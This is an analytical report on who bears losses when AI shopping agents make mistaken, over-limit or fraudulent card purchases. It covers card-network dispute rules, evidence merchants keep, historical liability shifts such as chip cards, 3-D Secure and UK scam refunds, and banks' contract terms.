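President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the US law on stablecoins, on 18 July 2025, although FBT Gibbons also describes it as a bill still moving through Congress. The Act requires issuers to redeem their coins, back them with reserves, and be able to freeze them when a lawful order requires it. The firm is right that the Act creates no consumer dispute process like Regulation E's. The Act protects the customer if the issuer runs short of money, but it doesn't help the customer recover $480 from an airline that sold the agent a ticket for the wrong day. The customer's best protection against the $700 fare is a wallet that refuses to send more than $500.

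## Handling chargebacks on agent purchases

The law decides how much a bank owes its customer. For card payments, the networks' chargeback rules then determine whether the bank can recover that money from the merchant. Those rules sort complaints into categories, none of which covers an agent that bought the wrong thing.

### From complaint to ruling

Suppose the customer complains about the airline's $480 charge. The issuer asks what went wrong and looks for a match on the network's list of valid complaints, which the industry calls reason codes and Visa calls dispute conditions. Visa's *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (2024) sorts them into fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes. The issuer's choice determines which evidence can help the airline. For example, proof that the plane left on time doesn't rebut a claim that a thief bought the ticket.

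If a condition fits, the issuer sends the dispute to the airline's acquirer, which can take the $480 from the airline's account. The airline either accepts the loss or sends documents in its defence before a deadline. The acquirer passes the documents to the issuer. If the two banks still disagree, they can ask the network to rule, which is called arbitration.

If the merchant's account is empty, the acquirer (the bank or processor that signed up the merchant) has to cover the loss. For example, if a fake travel site takes $480 from a customer's agent and disappears, the customer can dispute the payment for non-delivery, and the acquirer pays.

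The agent developer has no formal role in the chargeback process. TinyFish's *Four stories about the same purchase* reports that Visa's rulebook also gives the developer no role in issuer approval, clearing or settlement. No public rule covers how the developer's record of the chat would get into the dispute file or how much weight the issuer should give it.

Banks can resolve some complaints before they become disputes. Visa's Order Insight service shows banks the details of a purchase, which helps when a customer doesn't recognise a charge. If an airline's record showed that an AI agent had bought a flight, the bank could tell the customer that the agent was their own.

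### What the networks' rules require

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's provisions on agents to 18 April 2026. The provisions mainly concern the "agentic payment provider", the company that lets customers place orders through an agent. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the provider must register with Visa, authenticate the customer's instruction, enforce limits that match what the customer delegated, and keep records.

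TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes some of the rules. They require "cardholder-defined payment instructions" and storage of order confirmations for 120 days. They also make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", and the cardholder must acknowledge this.

That clause should help merchants, because a customer can't escape a charge just by blaming the agent. But Visa's rules bind only banks and the companies that work with them, so the customer accepts this responsibility only through the acknowledgement, which can't remove a refund right guaranteed by law. Visa also promises customers "zero liability" for unauthorised charges, and Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026) says Visa has confirmed that this promise covers agents' purchases. The promise and the clause are compatible if a purchase by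 a hijacked agent counts as unauthorised and a purchase an agent makes by mistake doesn't. It is less clear whether a purchase that breaks the customer's stated limit counts as unauthorised.

The storage period may be too short for travel purchases. If a customer's agent booked a flight in early January for 8 May, the customer would not know until that day whether the plane was leaving. By then, the order would be at least 120 days old.

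Mastercard has published less than Visa about agent purchases. FBT Gibbons found nothing about agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules in April, and TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* found no reason code for agents in Mastercard's public chargeback guide of May 2026. Goodwin wrote in June that both networks had issued "new rules or guidance", but every specific requirement it describes is Visa's. An issuer handling a Mastercard dispute over an agent purchase therefore has to use an existing code, such as 4837 for a purchase the cardholder denies authorising.

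Visa doesn't have a chargeback code for purchases made by agents. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that Visa is developing dispute rules for these purchases, partly because banks expect calls from customers who say the agent misunderstood their request.

EMVCo, the card specifications body, has set up a task force on agent payments, according to *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* by Suresh, who leads work on agent shopping at the payment processor Worldpay. In November 2025 EMVCo said its specifications for 3-D Secure and tokens could "be developed and enhanced" for agents (*Card Networks in the Agentic Era*). A common format for the customer's instruction would make disputes easier to judge, but the task force can't decide who pays. Suresh hopes its work will lead to new liability rules but says only the card networks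 can close the gap in the current rules at scale.

### Five disputes over the Lisbon flight

| What happened | Likely Visa condition | Most useful evidence | Who probably loses today | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the customer's card or agent | 10.4, fraud without the card present | Result of the authentication check | Airline, or the issuer if the check succeeded | Fairly sure |
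| The agent pays $700 against a $500 limit | 10.4, for lack of a better one | The limit, and proof of who received it | Airline if nobody authenticated the customer, otherwise open | Unsure |
| The agent pays $480 for a flight on 9 May | 13.3, not as described, or 13.7, cancelled | The itinerary and the refund terms | Customer, if the airline contests the dispute | Moderately sure |
| The airline cancels the flight and keeps the money | 13.1, services not received | Proof of a refund | Airline | Very sure |
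| The customer wanted the flight but denies it | 10.4 | Signed mandate, boarding record | Airline, unless it has good records | Moderately sure |

When a thief buys the ticket, who bears the loss depends mostly on Visa Secure, Visa's version of 3-D Secure. A successful check usually moves the loss to the issuer. Under Visa's guide, an airline is also protected if it attempted the check but the issuer or the cardholder wasn't taking part. It isn't protected if it never attempted the check.

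Suresh says the same logic generally applies to agents. If the agent authenticates properly and pays with a correctly issued token, the issuer carries the fraud risk. The same article says "no liability shift exists yet", which seems to mean that the networks haven't created a new one for agents. If the agent typed in a stolen card number and nobody authenticated the customer, the airline pays. If the real cardholder complains before 8 May, the airline can at least cancel the thief's ticket and resell the seat, which a shop can't do with a pair of trainers it has already posted.

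The dispute over the $700 fare is the most uncertain of the five. A payment with one of Visa's agent credentials should fail at that price, so the dispute is more likely when the $500 limit existed only in the chat. Visa's condition 12.5 is for incorrect amounts, but it covers arithmetic mistakes and totals that the merchant changed afterwards. The airline could answer a dispute under that condition with a receipt for $700.

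That leaves condition 10.4, which is for cardholders who say they did not "authorize or participate in" the payment. This customer did send the agent shopping, so the claim doesn't fit well, but an issuer that wants to help has few other options. If Visa Secure authenticated the customer, the airline is protected regardless of the limit, and the issuer and the customer must settle the matter between themselves. If the airline's own systems received a mandate with a $500 limit and charged $700 anyway, the airline would have little reason to complain about losing the dispute.

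Visa has another procedure, called compliance, for losses caused by a breach of its rules when no dispute condition applies. An issuer might try it against a provider that failed to enforce a customer's limit. But compliance cases are between banks in Visa's network, and it isn't clear which bank would be responsible for a provider that plays no part in settlement.

### A ticket for the wrong day

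The airline described the 9 May flight accurately and would have flown the customer on that date, so in theory it should win a dispute under condition 13.3. *Agentic Commerce* (Eaton, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a television arrives on time and matches its description, but the customer decides a week later that the AI chose badly.

Lawyers and processors disagree about what happens in practice. Goodwin expects customers who simply dislike a purchase to claim that they didn't receive what they agreed to buy, and says the merchant "bears the loss in practice". Suresh says merchants can often win such cases, but that fighting them one by one is expensive. Both may be right, since a merchant that doesn't respond loses automatically, but neither gives any figures.

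The customer could more easily challenge the airline's refund terms. Visa's guide requires a website to show its refund policy either before the final checkout, with a button or box to accept it, or on the checkout screen, near the button that submits the order. An agent using the airline's web pages will click one of these buttons, and under Visa's responsibility clause the click presumably counts as the customer's. An order that arrives through a protocol may involve no page or button, so if the customer cancelled the next morning and the airline refused a refund, they could argue under condition 13.7 that the airline never properly disclosed that the fare was non-refundable.

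Goodwin advises merchants to show customers their terms before the agent completes the purchase. That's sensible when the customer is approving the basket, but an agent that buys a plane ticket overnight is meant to do so without waking the customer. An airline could instead send the terms to the customer's phone with the confirmation and allow free cancellation for a few hours. Even without such a policy, customers who find that the agent booked the wrong date should contact the airline before their bank, because many fares can be cancelled for free soon after booking.

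Goodwin also describes an agent that books a connecting flight matching every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The customer could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. This is a fair argument against the agent developer, and Goodwin notes that following Visa's rules doesn't protect a developer from claims that its agent exceeded its authority. Whether it is a fair argument against the airline depends on how the agent booked the trip. An airline that sold both flights as one ticket chose to offer that connection. If the agent combined tickets from two airlines, neither airline did anything wrong.

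### Cancelled flights and false claims

A cancelled flight is the simplest dispute, because it doesn't matter who placed the order. Under Visa's condition 13.1, the airline loses unless it can show that it provided the flight or has already refunded the money. An agent can still complicate the dispute after the sale. If the airline emails the agent to offer a seat the following day and the agent accepts, the airline will say that the customer agreed to the change, even though the customer may not have heard about it until they reached the airport.

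False claims are much harder to recognise. In what the payments industry calls friendly fraud, a customer disputes a purchase they really made. Such a customer can now blame an agent, an excuse Suresh summarises as "my agent went rogue". If the customer flew to Lisbon and back, the airline's boarding records should settle the dispute. But if the customer changed their mind and stayed at home, the airline has a paid ticket, an unused seat and a denial, the same evidence it would have if the agent had really been hijacked.

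A merchant's usual evidence in a fraud dispute includes the device, the internet address, the security-code result and proof of delivery. Evidora points out that after an agent purchase, a merchant can often prove that the agent acted but not that a person allowed it to. Suresh calls a dispute without a signed mandate "a coin flip" and says issuers tend to side with the cardholder. A mandate signed on the customer's own phone would be strong evidence against a false denial, but it should not be treated as conclusive, because a thief who has taken over the phone can sign one too.

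### Compelling Evidence 3.0

Visa protects merchants from false fraud claims mainly through a rule called Compelling Evidence 3.0. The rule is based on the premise that a thief is unlikely to use the same device and account as the cardholder, so a disputed payment that closely resembles earlier, undisputed ones probably came from the same person.

To use the rule, the merchant needs two earlier payments by the cardholder that settled between 120 and 365 days before the dispute and that the issuer never reported as fraud. Both must share at least two details with the disputed payment. One must be the IP address, the device ID or the device fingerprint. The other can be another item from that list, the customer's login or the full delivery address. The merchant also describes what the customer bought each time. A match gives the merchant a recognised answer to a dispute under condition 10.4.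 Visa says merchants have also been able to use this evidence in Order Insight since an April 2026 update, so a match can stop a false claim before it becomes a dispute.

The Lisbon customer has never used the airline, so the rule can't help in that case. A supermarket example better shows how agents affect the rule. Say a customer ordered groceries from their phone in January and February, had a cloud-based agent place an order in July, and disputed that order in August. The login and delivery address match the earlier orders. But the agent used a data-centre IP address and a fresh cloud browser, so nothing from the device list matches, and the supermarket can't use the rule. The customer may well be lying, and two years earlier the supermarket would probably have won the dispute.

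Shared IP addresses can also produce the opposite error. Suppose the customer's agent placed all three orders, and its developer runs every customer's agent from the same few IP addresses in nearly identical browsers. The IP address and the fingerprint now match, which satisfies the rule. They would also match if a thief had entered the stolen card number into an account with the same agent and sent the groceries to another house. The rule doesn't require the delivery address to match if two other details do. A genuine victim could then appear to be lying. The law would still entitle the victim to a refund, so the issuer would probably have to absorb the loss.

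Agents that run in the customer's own browser cause neither problem. For cloud agents, Visa would need a detail that stays the same for each customer and differs between customers. A developer's web signature doesn't qualify, because all of that developer's customers share it. An identifier for each customer's agent might qualify if the developer couldn't reassign it and Visa accepted it in place of a device identifier.

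The rule will also take time to become useful for agent purchases, whatever Visa changes. Forter first detected Muse in the week of 21 September 2026, and a payment from that Monday won't be 120 days old until 19 January 2027. Until then, merchants will have almost no Muse orders old enough to count as history.

### American Express's promise to cardholders

American Express launched Amex Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026, alongside a kit for agent developers. Suresh describes the protection as a commitment to back purchases that registered agents make for cardholders. It would therefore not cover a cardholder whose unregistered agent typed a card number into a web page.

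This goes further than the dispute conditions if it covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. Suresh's account doesn't list which errors qualify or what a customer has to prove, so it's unclear whether American Express would refund the 9 May ticket. Refunding every disappointing purchase would be expensive and easy to abuse, so American Express probably sets some conditions.

Whether the airline loses money depends on who funds the refund. Where American Express is the issuer, it could pay the customer the $480 itself, or it could refund the customer and then recover the $480 from the airline through a chargeback. Suresh warns that the protection covers the cardholder and doesn't settle how much the merchant loses when the dispute is about the agent's behaviour. Merchants shouldn't treat it as insurance for their own sales.

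### What one dispute costs

Visa's guide tells merchants that a dispute can cost them the payment, the goods and the staff time spent answering it. Take a shop that sells an agent a pair of shoes for $218, Forter's average agent order. Assume for illustration that the shoes cost the shop $150, that the acquirer charges $20 for any dispute, and that preparing a reply takes $30 of staff time:

| | Accept the dispute | Contest it and win | Contest it and lose |
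|---|---|---|---|
| Payment kept | $0 | $218 | $0 |
| Shoes | −$150 | −$150 | −$150 |
| Dispute fee | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 |
| Staff time | $0 | −$30 | −$30 |
| Result | −$170 | $18 | −$200 |

Replying to the chargeback costs the shop $30 and might save it $218, so it is worth doing if the chance of winning is above about 14%. For a $480 ticket, the threshold would be about 6%. For a $25 phone case, the shop would lose money by replying even if it were certain to win, so shops will rarely contest false claims about cheap goods.

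A return is usually much cheaper for the seller than a dispute. If the customer sends the shoes back unworn, the shop refunds $218 but gets back $150 of stock and pays no dispute fee. A shop that takes orders from agents therefore has a good reason to make returns easy, especially when the customer never saw the product before it arrived. The airline can likewise let customers cancel while it still has time to resell the seat.

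Disputes can also threaten a merchant's ability to take cards. Visa counts each merchant's disputes every month and notifies the acquirer when there are too many. Goodwin warns that processors may penalise or drop merchants with high dispute rates.

Suppose Visa's limit on disputes were 1.5% of a merchant's card payments, and a shop took 100,000 payments a month, with disputes on 0.3% of those made by people. If agents placed 1,000 of the orders, the shop's dispute rate would be about 1.3% even if customers disputed every agent order. If agents placed 20,000, the shop would reach the limit once customers disputed 6.3% of them. At present volumes, agents' purchases are unlikely to push a large shop over the limit. A small shop that sells mostly to agents could exceed it much more easily.

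### Records to keep for each order

Goodwin says a voice prompt or a ticked box isn't enough, because the record has to establish what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. The merchant often doesn't have that information. It can still keep the parts it receives:

- The order exactly as the agent submitted it, including the travel dates or product ID. This is the airline's best answer to a complaint about the 9 May ticket.
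- The agent's web signature and the name of its developer. They help show that Visa's responsibility clause applies.
- Any mandate or instruction that came with the order, and the result of the merchant's check on it.
- The result of any 3-D Secure or passkey check, which often decides a fraud dispute by itself.
- The refund policy in force that day, and how the agent accepted it.
- The customer's login, delivery address, internet address and device details. Compelling Evidence 3.0 looks back as far as 365 days before the dispute, so a merchant that deletes these after 120 days can't use it.
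- Messages sent to the customer's own phone or email. Somebody who received a confirmation on the night of the purchase and said nothing for six weeks makes a less convincing fraud victim.
- Proof of delivery, or for an airline, a record of who boarded.

A large retailer can require the agent developer, by contract, to give it access to the customer's original request and to cover some losses. Goodwin notes that smaller merchants are less likely to have the bargaining power to get these terms.

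Keeping more records won't always help the merchant. If the airline stored a mandate for a flight on 8 May but sold a ticket for 9 May, its records would support the customer's dispute.

### Warnings of a surge

Chargebacks911, a company that manages disputes for merchants, has warned that the industry is deploying agent payments without working out how to handle the resulting disputes (The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*). Eaton made the same case on the company's website in July 2026. The $700 fare shows that the gap in the rules is real. But Eaton gives no figures on disputes over agents' purchases, and the company benefits financially when merchants worry about such disputes.

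Nobody else has published a dispute rate for agents' purchases either, but the number of purchases roughly limits how many disputes there can be. At Forter's average of $218 per order, the $20 million that Stripe counted from Black Friday to Cyber Monday is about 92,000 orders. If customers disputed 1% of them, banks would handle around 900 cases. Even at 5%, which would be alarming for any merchant, they would handle about 4,600. The estimate is rough because the two companies count different merchants, but the true number would have to be many times higher to suggest a surge this winter. Most disputes over those orders haven't arrived yet, because customers often complain weeks after a purchase.

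Some complaints about agents will replace older ones, because a customer willing to lie about a purchase can already claim that the card was stolen. Such false claims were common enough that Visa said in 2023 that its new dispute rules could save small businesses more than $1 billion over five years. Although Visa was forecasting the effect of its own rules, the figure suggests that merchants had a serious problem before agents began shopping for people. Honest complaints about misdirected purchases are more likely to add to the total, since a person who books a flight by hand and gets the date wrong usually knows that the mistake was their own.

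Eaton also points out that an agent's order can come with the customer's instructions, the limits and the approval history, whereas an ordinary card record shows little more than a merchant, a time and an amount. If merchants and banks could see the agent's records, they could settle many disputes faster than they do now, which counts against the company's own warning. For the 9 May ticket, one line of the chat would show the bank that the agent had made the mistake, but Visa's conditions would still give the bank no way to charge the agent's developer.

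## How earlier payment systems assigned fraud losses

Whether a bank should be able to charge the agent's developer for a fraud loss depends on the purpose of the rules that assign losses. Banks can rarely recover money from a thief, so one of the innocent parties has to bear the loss, as *An examination of the fraud liability shift* points out. Legal scholars have proposed principles for choosing that party, and three past changes in payment rules show the effects of such choices.

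### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the total cost of accidents, counting both the harm and what people spend to prevent it. A loss should therefore usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to pay for any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents.

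Suppose criminals with copied cards steal $10,000 a year at one shop. The issuer could prevent $8,000 of this with monitoring that costs $2,000. The shop could prevent the same $8,000 by checking identity documents, which takes $5,000 of staff time. If the issuer bears the losses, it buys the monitoring, and fraud and prevention together cost $4,000. If the shop bears them, it checks documents, and the total is $7,000. If cardholders bear them and can do nothing about copied cards, the total stays at $10,000.

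The shop could instead pay the issuer to do the monitoring. Any price between $2,000 and $5,000 would leave both better off, so if bargaining were free, the cheaper precaution would be taken no matter who bore the loss at first. But a shop takes cards from thousands of issuers and can't negotiate with each one. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) propose in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that when nobody is sure who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily strike a deal that gets the right party to act. They also accept that a society may choose a different rule because it cares who ends up richer or poorer.

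A card network seems well placed to make such deals, since its rules bind banks and, through acquirers, merchants. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* agrees, arguing that no single party is likely to be the cheapest avoider and that private firms can coordinate precautions better than a public body. Levitin (2011) is much more skeptical in *Private Disordering*, arguing that networks often put losses on the party least able to leave when costs rise, even if it can do little about fraud. A small shop whose customers all carry Visa cards is in roughly that position.

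### Cooter and Rubin's three principles

Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied this kind of reasoning to banks and their customers in a 1987 article, *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments*. Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* lists their three principles as loss spreading, loss reduction and loss imposition. Loss spreading assigns a loss to the party that can absorb it most easily, usually a bank with millions of accounts. Loss reduction assigns it to the party that can prevent it most cheaply, and loss imposition favours rules that cost little to apply. These principles roughly match the costs that Calabresi wanted to minimise, which Pardolesi and Tassone list in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* as the costs of accidents and their prevention, risk-spreading and administration.

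The principles agree when only the bank can prevent a loss. The bank should then pay, whether or not it was careless.

Making the customer bear a loss because they can easily prevent it can conflict with assigning it to whoever can best absorb it. Only the customer knows that their card is missing, so making them bear part of the loss encourages them to report it. But a $480 loss that a bank would barely notice could leave the customer unable to pay the rent. Another conflict arises when some customers are more careful than others. Charging only the careless ones would give everybody a better incentive, but somebody has to find out who was careless, and it makes little sense to spend $300 investigating a $480 payment.

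When both the bank and the customer can help reduce fraud losses, Cooter and Rubin propose dividing those losses by a fixed rule that ignores carelessness and keeps the customer's share low. The $50 limit on a customer's liability for American debit card fraud follows that pattern. American cheque law, by contrast, lets a bank argue that the customer's negligence contributed to a forgery.

Making customers bear fraud losses can encourage them to be careful only if they notice the incentive. Facciolo cites a man who went through his late mother's bank account and found that a pornography website had taken $75 a month for five years, or $4,500 in total, without either parent noticing. A harsher rule would hardly have helped the couple, since they weren't reading their statements. Ronald Mann, another scholar Facciolo discusses, thinks customers still have some reason to be careful even when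 the bank refunds everything, because getting a refund is a nuisance. Mann also explains that card systems put most losses on their operators because only the operators control the technology that best reduces fraud. Rogers, in *The Basic Principle of Loss Allocation for Unauthorized Checks*, likewise favours making a payment system's providers, rather than its users, bear losses that nobody could have prevented.

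### The American chip-card shift of 2015

A chip card produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copied card useless at a terminal that reads the chip. Both the card and the terminal need the technology, so no party can prevent the fraud alone. Chip cards cost about $2 each to make, compared with pennies for magnetic-stripe cards, according to one estimate cited by the Mercatus Center. Merchants also had to buy new terminals.

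From 1 October 2015, American card networks assigned losses from counterfeit cards to whichever side lagged behind in adopting chips. A merchant bore the loss if the issuer had supplied a chip card and the shop had no terminal to read it. If both sides or neither had adopted chips, the issuer still paid. Petrol stations had until October 2020 to adopt chip terminals.

The Kansas City Fed reported in February 2025 that the share of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

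The effect on fraud was less impressive. Kansas City Fed figures show that counterfeit fraud on debit networks such as Visa and Mastercard fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 by 2021. Visa's figures, reported by PYMNTS, show total counterfeit losses falling 49% between September 2015 and December 2018. Both can be right, because Visa measured total dollar losses and its figures end before the later rise, while the Fed measured fraud as a share of spending and covered only debit cards.

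One likely reason for the rebound is that criminals kept copying magnetic stripes. They put the copied data on cards with deliberately damaged chips so that terminals would read the stripe instead. Fraud with lost and stolen cards almost tripled on the same networks, from 1.6 to 4.5 basis points, and most of those payments needed no PIN. On the smaller networks that traditionally use PINs, counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 to 1.7 basis points. The liability rule led merchants to install chip terminals but did not encourage anyone to require a PIN.

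### Whether fraud moved online

The usual account is that chip cards led criminals to move from shops to websites. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, published in December 2025, repeats this account and attributes 54% of debit card fraud losses in 2023 to payments made without the card present.

Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found a much weaker effect. On the larger debit networks, the online fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before chips could have had much influence. Over the next two years it rose by less than 2 basis points. But online spending on those networks grew fivefold between 2011 and 2021, to $1.8 trillion, so online fraud would have grown fivefold even at a constant rate. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had little need to move online while the magnetic stripe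 still worked, and that online shops already had fairly good defences. In many other countries, online fraud did surge after chips were introduced.

The growth of online shopping also changed who pays, because merchants bear most online fraud. The Federal Reserve's figures cover debit cards from banks with more than $10 billion in assets:

| Share of fraud losses | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
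| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% |

The rise in the cardholders' share is surprising because the legal limits on their liability didn't change between 2011 and 2021. Prepaid cards account for part of the rise. The Kansas City Fed suggests that issuers may also have become stricter about refunds or cardholders slower to report fraud, but it doesn't know the cause. Whatever the cause, a legal limit on liability doesn't guarantee that customers will get their money back.

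### 3-D Secure and the abandoned basket

Card networks originally made merchants bear the risk of fraud when they accepted an online payment without seeing the card. Visa changed the terms in the early 2000s when it launched Verified by Visa, the first version of its 3-D Secure service, and Mastercard followed with SecureCode. According to *3DS liability shift*, the networks offered merchants an explicit bargain under which the issuer takes on the fraud loss if it authenticates the cardholder.

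This fits the theory fairly well. The issuer knows the cardholder and can judge whether a login looks right, so it should bear the loss when it judges wrongly. Ravelin, a fraud-prevention company, describes some exceptions. Merchants in a network's fraud-monitoring programme may not get this protection from fraud losses, and later merchant-initiated payments in a recurring series don't get it. An airline that managed to classify an agent's overnight purchase as merchant-initiated might therefore lose the protection.

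If the issuer asks for a code and the shopper gives up, the merchant loses the sale. Stripe's *Shopping cart abandonment when implementing 3D Secure* lists slow checks, forgotten passwords, failed authentication and distrust of an unfamiliar screen among the reasons shoppers leave. Reliable public figures on how many leave are hard to find, but Hayashi's data can be used to estimate how many lost sales would cancel out a merchant's savings on fraud. In 2021 online fraud cost merchants 13.4 basis points of debit spending on the larger networks, or $1,340 per $1 million of sales. A shop with a 10% profit margin would lose the same amount if 3-D Secure drove away $13,400 of those sales, or about 1.3%. This estimate assumes that the check would shift every fraud loss to issuers, and it leaves out dispute fees, which would make the check somewhat more attractive to merchants.

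That may help explain why American merchants have used 3-D Secure much less than European ones. Issuers' loss rate from online fraud on those networks stayed at around 4 basis points from 2011 to 2021, while merchants' loss rate rose from 10.0 to 13.4 basis points.

It's harder to show that the liability shift reduces fraud. Online fraud rates in Australia and France, where 3-D Secure is common, have fallen since the mid-2010s. But those countries also adopted tokens, better statistical models and strong customer authentication, and until recently their rates were higher than the American rate. An issuer that takes on the risk may also decline more payments, as the approval cut-off implies, which reduces fraud but turns away honest customers too.

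### Britain's 50:50 rule for scam victims

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks somebody into sending a bank transfer, for example as a deposit on a flat that doesn't exist. The victim approved the payment, so the refund rules for unauthorised payments don't apply. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most such victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who took too little care, but they can do neither if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the loss.

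The change was bigger for receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing before. They hold the accounts criminals use to collect the money, so unlike sending banks, they can spot a new account that takes in large payments from strangers and empties within minutes.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned an evaluation of the first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) put the monthly value of these scams 21% below its 2023 average, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks' extra spending on prevention and administration used up much of that benefit:

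| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | +73 |
| Extra costs for payment firms | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit | +17 to +29 |
| Expected fall in scams not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit including both | −4 to +8 |

Frontier Economics still thinks the true benefit is probably positive, because it believes scams would have grown without the rule. Nobody can check this directly because the rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. The best evidence is that fraud fell most at firms where it had been highest. The new incentive would produce that pattern, but so would chance, because firms with an unusually bad 2023 could expect a better year anyway. Some firms also said they were already strengthening their controls for other reasons.

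Refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%. PSR (2026) reports 88% over the first 18 months, but this figure excludes losses that the rule doesn't cover, such as international payments. The regulator also found no sign that people had become significantly less careful, a common worry about generous refunds. This is weak reassurance, because only 24% of consumers in a survey knew about the rule, and it couldn't have made the others less careful.

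The exception for careless customers is the kind of test Cooter and Rubin wanted to avoid. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because they recorded cases differently but also because they applied the exceptions differently.

### What carries over to agents

The chip-card rule shows how quickly companies will adopt a specific check when they bear the fraud losses for not having it. It was easy to verify that a merchant had installed a chip-reading terminal, and a rule that requires checking the agent's token or comparing the order with the mandate could be equally clear. But such a rule would probably lead companies to add that check and little else. For example, a merchant that is liable only for failing to check the price limit has no extra reason to compare travel dates.

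The British rule suggests looking for a party that can detect a problem but has never had to pay for it. It also shows how losses can move to payments that a rule doesn't cover. If liability rules make registered agents safer, criminals may turn to agents that type in ordinary card numbers or pay in stablecoins.

The comparison is weakest for the 9 May ticket, because all three precedents deal with criminals and there is no criminal in a misdirected purchase. Mann would assign losses to system operators because they alone control the relevant technology, but that technology now includes the agent, which its developer controls. Cooter and Rubin's theory divides losses between a bank and its customer, so it would have to include another party to cover this case.

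### Developers outside the network's contracts

Adding that party is difficult because card networks enforce their rules through contracts. An article by Edward Morse and Vasant Raval, presented in Public Citizen's *Paper on Payment Card Security Measures*, describes fines and sanctions that the networks impose under these contracts. If a merchant breaks a network's rules, the network can charge the acquirer, which recovers the money under its own agreement with the merchant.

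A developer that builds an agent to type card numbers into web pages may have no contract with Visa, Mastercard or any acquirer. Without one, the network can't fine the developer or send it a chargeback, even if its agent clearly caused the loss. An opinion article in American Banker argues that networks can't verify agents on their own because the checking has to happen before the payment reaches them.

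A developer that joins a network's programme accepts its conditions and risks losing access to agent tokens if it breaks them. Networks can't impose that penalty on a developer that stays out, so they can only move the loss between the banks and merchants they have contracts with. Levitin's warning applies here, because a merchant that can't tell an agent from a person can't avoid the loss by refusing the agent.

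The customer does have a contract with the developer, but few people will negotiate the terms of a shopping app or sue over a $480 ticket. A wallet or bank that deals with the developer on behalf of many customers could bargain far more easily, which is what matters under Calabresi and Melamed's fallback.

Legislation can make companies cover fraud losses even if they never agreed to. Before October 2024, Britain had a voluntary code for banks on refunding scam victims. In 2023, members refunded 68% of their customers' losses. Firms outside the code refunded 17%, or 48% including TSB, a bank that had its own refund guarantee. The 2024 rule made refunds compulsory for payment firms but not for the online platforms and telecoms companies where many scams begin. Some of those Frontier Economics consulted objected to this gap, and the PSR says technology and telecoms firms must play their part.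 For now, it plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use, which may embarrass those companies but won't make them pay for any of the losses.

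## Which checks belong with banks and merchants and which with agent developers

Contracts will largely determine who pays for an agent's mistakes until lawmakers or card networks write rules for agent developers. Several American banks and OpenAI have written their contracts so that the customer usually pays.

### What banks want, and what their terms say

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia published a joint report, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, the report has five principles: transparency, security, privacy and data protection, consumer choice, and compatibility between platforms (*Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*, 2026). The banks also want AI companies to follow payment processing standards.

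The banks want disclosure when an agent takes part in a purchase, and they want developers to be more open about how agents make decisions, according to The Express Tribune. They also worry that agents will steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) describes the record they want, which would cover what the customer asked for, what the customer authorised, and what happened before and after the payment.

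Such a record would show the mistake with the 9 May ticket, but none of the five principles covers who should refund the $480.

Some American banks have answered that question in their terms. Citi now treats anything an outside agent does with a customer's login as authorised by the customer, even if the details are "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", according to Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). PNC and Citizens gave customers similar warnings in the same week of November. Citi's clause on leaks probably goes further than US law allows, because customers can't sign away their protection against thieves. It also concerns logins, so it shouldn't affect someone whose agent pays with a token. Digital Royalty, a British software firm, read the terms of nine banks and accounts used by small businesses in the UK and found that none mentioned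 outside agents.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out of customers' accounts. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, as Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Bank of America says it will limit agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. The limits protect customers from hijacked agents, but they also help the bank keep cheap deposits that a properly working agent could move elsewhere.

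### What agent developers disclaim

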